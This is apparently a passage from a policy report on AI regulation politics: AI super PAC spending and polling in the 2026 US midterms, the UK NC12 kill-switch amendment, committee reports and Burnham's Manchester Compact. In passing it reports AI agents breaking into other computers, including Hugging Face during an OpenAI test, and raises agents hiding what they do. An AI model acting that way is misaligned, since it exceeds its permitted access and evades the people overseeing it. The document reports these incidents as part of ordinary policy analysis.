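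That is encouraging for the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, which have sponsors and opponents in both parties. Naming the Republican and Democratic sponsors side by side in a press release takes little effort and probably helps, and sponsors can do it without pretending that everyone agrees.

Evidence also supports choosing messengers whom sceptical voters already trust. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran a month of online advertisements about climate change in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired general, an evangelical climate scientist and Bob Inglis, who had lost his seat in 2010. Republicans in the districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is happening and harmful. Campaigners on AI could recruit similar people, such as the evangelical leaders who signed the superintelligence statement, but persuading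 voters won't necessarily change how their senators vote.

Bullock's study provides experimental support for the third practice, explaining the policy in detail. A voter who knows that a bill requires companies to report break-ins can judge the bill by that requirement as well as by who sponsored it.

All three practices were tested on other subjects, and the remaining advice is mostly judgment. Nobody has tested Leticia García Martínez's rule of one message for every party against tailored messages. Denford and colleagues recommend "reframing" where ideology is the obstacle, but their study measured which states produce bills, not what persuades legislators. In Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, legislators of both parties responded about equally to economic and ethical themes, so tailoring the theme to the party may achieve little. An adviser can still emphasise national security to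 one member and consumer protection to another, provided both points are true and neither member would be surprised to read the other's briefing.

The advice to share credit also rests on judgment. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, Democrats who want a law should sometimes let a Republican announce it. This will be harder from January, when Democrats will chair every committee and have good reason to show what they can do.

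Campaigners could also avoid making Republicans choose between the bill and the president. Johnson's reading of the posts would let a Republican say that Trump is right to reject predictions of certain doom, and that companies should still report it when their agents break into someone else's computers. On 19 September Trump promised to create an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, which Congress had to create by law. Sponsors could include a version of the AI Force in the same bill. People who believe extinction is likely may find this approach too accommodating, and it leaves Trump's main claim unchallenged, though scientists can continue to challenge that claim in their own testimony.

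### The case for letting the parties fight

Many political scientists would question whether an issue this important should be kept out of party politics. E. E. Schattschneider, who led work on a 1950 report calling for more distinct American parties, argued that private bargaining favours those who already have power. When a conflict becomes public, more people join in, and the parties give them a clear choice. Voters can then reward or punish a party for the result.

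The Senate's September talks on AI fit his description of private bargaining uncomfortably well, because companies could comment on a draft that voters never saw. Voters also could not tell who was responsible for the delay. If Democrats had campaigned for a specific bill and Republicans against it, the country would at least have argued about its contents.

How much danger to accept in return for faster medical research or a lead over China is also a question of values. Experts can inform the decision, but they have no special right to make it. A consensus among politicians can be wrong, and an opposition party has a strong motive to point out the mistakes in it.

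Party-line laws can last. The Affordable Care Act passed without a Republican vote in 2010 and survived repeated attempts at repeal. The climate law of 2022 also passed without one, but in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits for clean energy. The health law may have lasted partly because millions of voters would have noticed losing their insurance. An AI safety law would be more like the climate law, since voters would be less likely to notice its main benefit, preventing a disaster. To become law, it would also have to get past the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto.

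The greater harm from a party fight is that people may stop updating their views. Future evidence could settle some of what the experts disagree about, such as whether agents will get better at hiding what they do. But if doubting AI risk became part of being a Republican and believing in it part of being a Democrat, another July break-in might change few Republican minds, and Democrats would be equally slow to notice if security improved and the danger receded.

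Schattschneider's argument is compatible with the parties agreeing on the facts. Republicans could attack the SAFE AI Act as too expensive and Democrats could defend it, while both relied on the same incident reports. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1957 fallout hearings gave members a common record, and mandatory reporting could do the same for AI.

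## Elections and campaign money

Lawmakers deciding how hard to push for AI rules have to think about who might pay for advertisements against them. In the 2026 midterms, much of the money that companies and activists spent on AI policy went through super PACs, American political funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A super PAC has to name its donors, but a non-profit that works alongside it usually doesn't.

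### The two networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, launched some months later to counter it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

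Some of Anthropic's support for Public First is indirect. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. That condition restricts Anthropic's own money, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money raised elsewhere for elections.

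Leading the Future presents itself as a coalition builder. By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, and it says anyone serious about safety should also work with both parties because a law needs 60 Senate votes. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto, who has argued that state rules would slow America in its race with China, says it backs a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Most bills now before Congress could fit that description, so a candidate offered the network's help should ask which duties it would accept.

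The other side's case starts from the fear that industry money will silence people. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he began donating after watching Leading the Future raise money. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry had an outsized influence on most candidates' positions. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them.

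Both networks have had trouble with their own backers or methods. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment. Critics already accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Public First's ties to the company leave it open to the same charge.

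### What the funds spent

The most often quoted spending figure, $250 million, includes cryptocurrency funds. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the crypto industry's share at $170 million. AI super PACs spent the rest, about $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats. Citing $250 million as AI spending therefore overstates it about threefold.

*AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported in March that the two industries had mostly lost there. White's figures show that crypto funds spent $12.8 million trying to stop two Illinois candidates who won, so AI's share of the $20 million was at most about $7 million.

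Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. The $63 million can't all be part of the $79 million, because Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million on one New York primary and about $10 million in the general election, which leaves at most $61 million for every other AI fund. Public First's total presumably includes spending on state races or its non-profit's work.

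Elon Musk of xAI gave more than $400 million, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). That is five times what all the AI super PACs spent, but counting it as AI money would be misleading because Musk has so many other interests.

The super PACs concentrated on primaries, where the two networks spent $50.7 million. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. The super PACs may also have preferred to befriend people who were sure to be in Congress.

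The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

### Why win rates mislead

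A fund can get a high win rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

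Public First's record of 10 out of 17 (59%) is well below 92% but slightly better than Fairshake's record in competitive races. The comparison means little until someone also sorts the 17 candidates by whether their races were competitive.

White, in *Election results*, classes a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side, which excludes the easy wins. Twelve such races had a result by the morning after the election, and the side that AI and crypto funds supported had lost nine of them. The funds had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). But crypto funds had spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so this result is mostly about crypto.

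White describes each race separately, which makes it possible to pick out the AI money. Three of the twelve races had none.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the same group | Lost |
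| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from the same group | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), at least partly from the same group | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Won the primary, lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost in November |
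| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation | Rutinel won |

The AI money in these races comes to about $10 million, an eighth of the $79 million. Roughly three-quarters of it backed the side that lost in November. Leading the Future backed the losing side in both of its races. Stan puts the group's South Carolina spending at $4.8 million, which would make its record slightly worse. The three funds that want stronger rules put about 72% of their $3.4 million behind the winning side. Four more competitive races were still too close to call.

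Party predicts the results better than AI money does, since eight of the nine Republicans in the table lost, regardless of which side funded them. Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost. If voters had mainly been punishing the industry's candidates and rewarding its critics, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's.

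The same caution applies to the safety side's best statistic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, report that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours regulating AI and data centres, won all six races it spent in. If each of its candidates had an 80% chance of winning without help, all six would still win about a quarter of the time, and more often in a year when one party did well everywhere. A better test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar seats where no AI fund spent money.

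### What voters were voting on

Few voters named AI as their main concern. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 0.5% said AI or data centres mattered most in deciding their vote, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 3% called AI the country's most important problem (both cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI at the bottom of the list of issues, with 1% saying it drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

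Yet Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Most of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. When a pollster asks for one issue, people name AI only if it matters more to them than issues such as the cost of living. When people rate each issue separately, they can call nearly all of them major, and more of them did so for corruption, prices and the war with Iran than for AI. Both the 56% and the Times figure also combine AI and data centres in a single answer, so neither shows how many people were worried about catastrophe.

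Opposition to data centres was the only one of the three main concerns about AI that voters could express directly. They voted on 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against development in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. In the remaining vote, Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed review requirement.

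People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell 2026) lists water, electricity, land and noise. A resident could vote for a ban on those grounds without objecting to a company training the same model in another state. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups also raised some broader complaints, including fears of surveillance and a description of the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings.

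Persily also noticed little difference between Democrats' and Republicans' votes in the areas that restricted data centres, whereas the New York Times/Siena poll in September had found more opposition among Democrats. Perhaps people care less about party when the building would be nearby. The 41 places are not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. In Ohio, however, a state poll in October found 71% in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres, a level of support that would be hard to reach without many Republicans.

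Opposition to data centres may have helped some candidates for Congress. Brown made the issue central to his campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers", while the winner in South Carolina called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win. That is plausible, but Democrats also won where nobody was arguing about them. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and one lost while the other won.

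The evidence about jobs is weaker, and much of it comes from conversations. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting. No ballot measure addressed jobs. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. He also wants to ban superintelligence, so it is impossible to tell how many votes each issue won him.

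Catastrophe was the least prominent AI issue in the campaign. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), but that count doesn't separate out warnings about loss of control. Campaigners could test whether such warnings win votes by showing different advertisements to randomly chosen voters and comparing how they vote.

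### Attention and silence

Campaign money doesn't necessarily draw attention to AI. Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but Curi found that their advertisements largely avoided the subject, so voters who saw them might not have known what the sponsors wanted.

In New York the attack itself became news. Bores told the Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. A critic of Leading the Future went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), claiming that the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. Both have an obvious motive to think so. It is easier to show that parties took notice. Hashim and colleagues report that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races.

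The same money can also persuade lawmakers to keep quiet. For example, after Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, the crypto fund Fairshake publicly took credit. A fund with $100 million needs to defeat only one or two lawmakers to worry hundreds of others. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes the advice that in many cases it would be "easier to say nothing". Spending records don't show this effect, because a fund spends nothing when a member decides not to sponsor a bill.

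Republicans who favour AI rules face pressure from the White House as well as from the funds. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia refused to back down on AI safety and won his state senate contest in June. Democrats can face attacks from both directions. A super PAC backed by President Trump attacked some of them for links to data centres, and Guardrails Alliance opposed others for their positions on AI. Some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance might help elect Republicans even less inclined to regulate.

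Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's funds less after November, and thinks a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act could pass early in 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, twice what all the AI funds spent in the nine races above. A Republican who kept a seat through the Democratic wave may also worry more about the next primary, and the funds have spent most heavily in primaries.

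Some people think the election reveals little about support for frontier AI rules, and they are probably right about the votes themselves. Hashim and colleagues, who want such rules to succeed, wrote beforehand that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI. They also quote Carson's remark about intense voters and add that single-issue voters on guns and abortion can be numerous enough to swing elections. But in a House race with 350,000 votes, 0.5% is only 1,750 people. Even if AI had made all of them switch sides, the margin would have moved by 3,500 votes, enough to change only a very close result. Many of them would have voted the same way regardless.

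Polls that ask directly about AI rules are much better evidence of support, and they show majorities in both parties. Buchanan's survey also suggests support, since voters who said AI hadn't driven their vote still listed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. An adviser can therefore tell a nervous member that AI rules are popular, but not that they won anyone a seat in 2026. El-Sayed will enter the Senate in January supporting a superintelligence ban, but colleagues who oppose the ban can fairly say that the election gave him no mandate for it.

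## Parliamentary systems: from backbench support to government policy

A British bill needs the support of ministers, but not 60 votes in the upper chamber or a president's signature. Super PACs play no part in British elections because the law caps what parties and outside campaigners may spend.

### Why backbenchers rarely pass laws

The House of Commons gives government business priority on most days. MPs who aren't ministers share thirteen Fridays a session for their own bills, and most of those bills never get a proper debate. A bill that has run out of time can still advance if nobody objects, but a single MP can stop it for the day by calling out "object", much as Ted Cruz stopped the AI Safety Board in the Senate. Alex Sobel's September bill to ban superintelligence is a backbencher's bill, so it faces the same obstacles. A government bill, by contrast, will "almost certainly" become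 law or carry over to the next session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*.

Each party also has whips, who tell its MPs how to vote. Well over a hundred government MPs are ministers or ministers' unpaid aides, and they have to resign before voting against the government. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so around 90 of its MPs would have had to vote with every opposition party to defeat the government. In May 2026, ControlAI had 93 supporters in Westminster, recruited mostly through private briefings. They were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 were MPs. Those MPs came from several parties and couldn't have defeated the government even if they had all voted together.

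Backbenchers have far more influence when they belong to the governing party and threaten something it wants. In June 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop the government's welfare bill, and within days ministers dropped the main cuts to disability benefits. Campaigners should therefore count the government's own MPs separately and estimate how many would defy the whips. Far fewer will do that than would sign a statement.

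### Two debates in the Lords

In January 2026 peers raised the threat from superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. García Martínez reports that peers also repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans, including whether it would consider a prohibition.

The Lords is a natural place to start because peers have no constituents to answer to and many have time to follow a technical subject. General debates there usually end without a vote, but a minister has to give a reply on the record that later questioners can follow up on. On the scale of uptake, the debates brought attention and led some peers to take a public position.

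### Amendment NC12

On 18 March Sobel proposed adding a clause, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the clause. The bill was a sensible choice because it was very likely to pass and already dealt with data centres. The clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would work as follows.

1. Ministers could make regulations that let the secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one.
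2. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines that as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.
3. Within seven days of an order, the secretary of state would have to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each chamber.
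4. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse a shutdown. Failing to do so would be a crime.
5. If officials stepped in to enforce these rules, for instance by switching systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel telling The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

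The clause covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. This gap matters more since July. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in a test at OpenAI, so a similar attack from a British data centre would probably fall outside the power. ControlAI also overstates the clause by saying that it defines superintelligence. The clause requires ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, and gives "superintelligent AI" as one example.

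Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed the proposals. MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside dozens of other amendments, and Sobel spoke. They voted on only three amendments, not including NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government won all three votes, the closest by 84 votes, and the bill then passed the Commons without a vote. NC12 therefore got as far as bill text, but nobody knows how many MPs would have supported it against the whips.

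### The government's own amendment

The government can later propose a version of an idea that the Commons has voted down. The Conservative Iain Duncan Smith proposed one of the three defeated amendments, which would have stopped Britain sharing information under the bill with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial. It lost by 162 votes to 246. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October the government proposed restricting international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This rule differs from Duncan Smith's, but it excludes China and the United Arab Emirates, the two countries he had discussed at greatest length.

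Something similar may have happened with AI. By early September peers were calling for a kill switch too, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. On 12 October the AI minister told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider using the cyber bill. A week later the government tabled its own AI amendment.

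Accounts of that amendment differ. Telecompaper describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Both could be accurate, since the first gives the amendment's purpose and the second gives the means.

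Neither account mentions a power to shut systems down, so ministers did not adopt NC12 in full. ControlAI can claim little credit for the timing, because the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation both came between the June debate and the October amendment.

Smith accepts that the risks are real and objects mainly to the lack of scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage, which probably left one day for both chambers to examine it. A determined British government can take wide powers before many people have read the legislation that grants them. Supporters of regulation have reason to worry too, because a debate might have exposed a gap like the one in NC12.

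### Two committees ask for a law

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs and which has members from both chambers, called for an AI bill. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee made 20 recommendations, including duties on both developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

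The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) summarises evidence on sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, the unfair flagging of workers for discipline and facial recognition in public places. It does not endorse the extinction warning. An adviser can cite the committee in support of an AI law and duties on developers, but would mislead an MP by citing it on loss of control.

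*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI. For example, the government has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt its deployment, and developers don't have to report incidents. The AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which may fail when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

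Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers can't dismiss the report as an opposition attack. But one of the seven, Chris Bloore, had co-sponsored NC12, and Sobel was behind both that clause and the September bill as well as chairing the other committee. A campaigner who presents the clause, the bill and the two committees as four independent signs of support is counting some people more than once.

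Select committees in Westminster can require ministers to respond, normally within two months, but can't amend or delay a bill. The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late, and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

### Burnham's statement

Ten days after that reply, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a possible "tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The loss-of-control warning now came from someone who could put a bill before Parliament.

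Burnham had asked the AI Security Institute to publish its briefing letter to him. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Publishing it was good practice because critics can now check the basis for his warning. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. Both signed the 2023 extinction statement, so Burnham would have done well to call a sceptic too.

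He proposed a Manchester Compact, to be agreed while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

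Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But when the Liaison Committee asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a bill.

### International principles or a British law first

The first argument for Burnham's order of work is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it can't easily control how a company trains one in California.

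A strict British law might also lead foreign companies to delay or withhold their models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Britain has no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial reasons must explain its 7%. Still, a country that relies on foreign models for its cyber defences has reason to be careful. In the June debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah reminded the House that the American government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

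Burnham also thinks Britain is well placed to bring others together. He had been presenting it as an "honest broker" since September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

Critics answer that Britain can do both. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an international convention as well as targeted laws and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and warns that each has limits on its own. The G20 summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham himself accepts that safeguards may have to start earlier. The G20 also works by consensus, so the Compact would need the agreement of Donald Trump, who calls fears of AI a hoax. G20 declarations aren't binding, so the Compact would still depend on each country to carry it out.

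The Compact also proposes that other countries do things British law doesn't require. The cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it wouldn't create a general duty for AI developers to report a loss of control.

The critics have a stronger case against pre-release approval than against incident reporting. Large developers already have to report serious incidents in California, so sending similar reports to the British government would take them little extra work and wouldn't get in the way of a treaty. A British power to approve every model before release is riskier, because a company could respond by releasing its models in Britain last. Burnham could introduce the reporting duty now and negotiate over the approval power.

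### Who meets ministers

Since policy depends heavily on ministers, it matters whom they meet. lgonza and a co-author went through official records from October 2024 to December 2025. They found that ministers at the technology department alone held 314 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, nearly five a week. Industry voices in the department's AI meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all voices from outside the industry had 28 combined and ControlAI had none.

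The imbalance is large by either figure, but the two aren't quite consistent. At 8.7 to 1, 28 outside voices imply about 244 from industry, well short of 314. Some of the industry's allies were presumably classified differently in the two figures.

These numbers can't fairly be compared with ControlAI's 160 or so briefings, though, and lgonza also cautions against doing so. Ministers have to publish their meetings with outside organisations but ordinary MPs don't, so it isn't publicly known how many backbenchers Google's staff met in the same months. A meeting with a minister is also worth more, because a minister can change policy. The official records are incomplete too, since they leave out special advisers and informal contact.

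The ratio also doesn't show what ministers heard. Many of the meetings were probably about investment or data centres, and companies disagree about regulation. Burnham's calls to Amodei and Hassabis would count as two contacts with industry, though he rang them to ask how worried they were. The figures do suggest that ministers hear too little from independent scientists. The new Cabinet committee could correct this by inviting some who share the companies' fears and some who reject them.

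### Canada and the European Union

Canada has a similar parliamentary system, and ControlAI's briefings there contributed to several committee hearings on superintelligence. The Liberals won the 2025 election without a majority, so they could not decide alone what committees would study. This made hearings easier to get than in a parliament where one party has a majority. The hearings have put the warning on the public record, but they have not led to a government bill on superintelligence.

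An earlier Canadian bill shows that government sponsorship doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. Ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill, which spent months in committee and died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025.

The European Union is the clearest case of lawmakers writing an AI law before the parties took sides. The European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, published a draft AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the pending bill. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, partly to protect European start-ups, so the main dispute was between countries rather than between left and right. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes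 to 46.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act let the Commission start fining these developers a year later. American companies must comply to sell in Europe, which weakens the argument that a law must wait for a global agreement. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so it is harder for a company to launch there last.

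### Which American obstacles recur

| Obstacle in Washington | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders control which bills get time | Stronger, because ministers set most of the timetable | The Commission alone can propose a law |
| 60-vote rule and presidential veto | Absent; the Lords can delay most bills by about a year | Absent, but a large majority of national governments must agree |
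| Dispute over preemption of state laws | Has not held up a bill | Common rules are the purpose of the law |
| Super PACs | Absent; companies rely on access to ministers | Absent; companies lobby officials and governments |
| Fear of losing to China | Mostly a fear of losing access to foreign models | Mostly a fear of harming European firms |
| Supporters want different laws | Recurs: a ban, a kill switch, a single regulator | Less of a problem once one bill was moving |

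Party discipline could help or hurt efforts to regulate AI. If Burnham decides on a bill, he can probably pass it without any opposition votes. In Washington, even with the 56 Senate seats that Democrats will hold from January 2027, a sponsor will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. But British legislators are also more likely to follow their party leader. If the Conservatives came out against AI rules, most of their MPs would vote against them, whatever they had signed.

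A majority can also repeal a law as easily as pass one, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. Developers will be slower to plan around rules that the next government may repeal. Campaigners therefore still have a reason to brief opposition MPs, who can't pass a law now but may become the ministers who decide whether to keep it.
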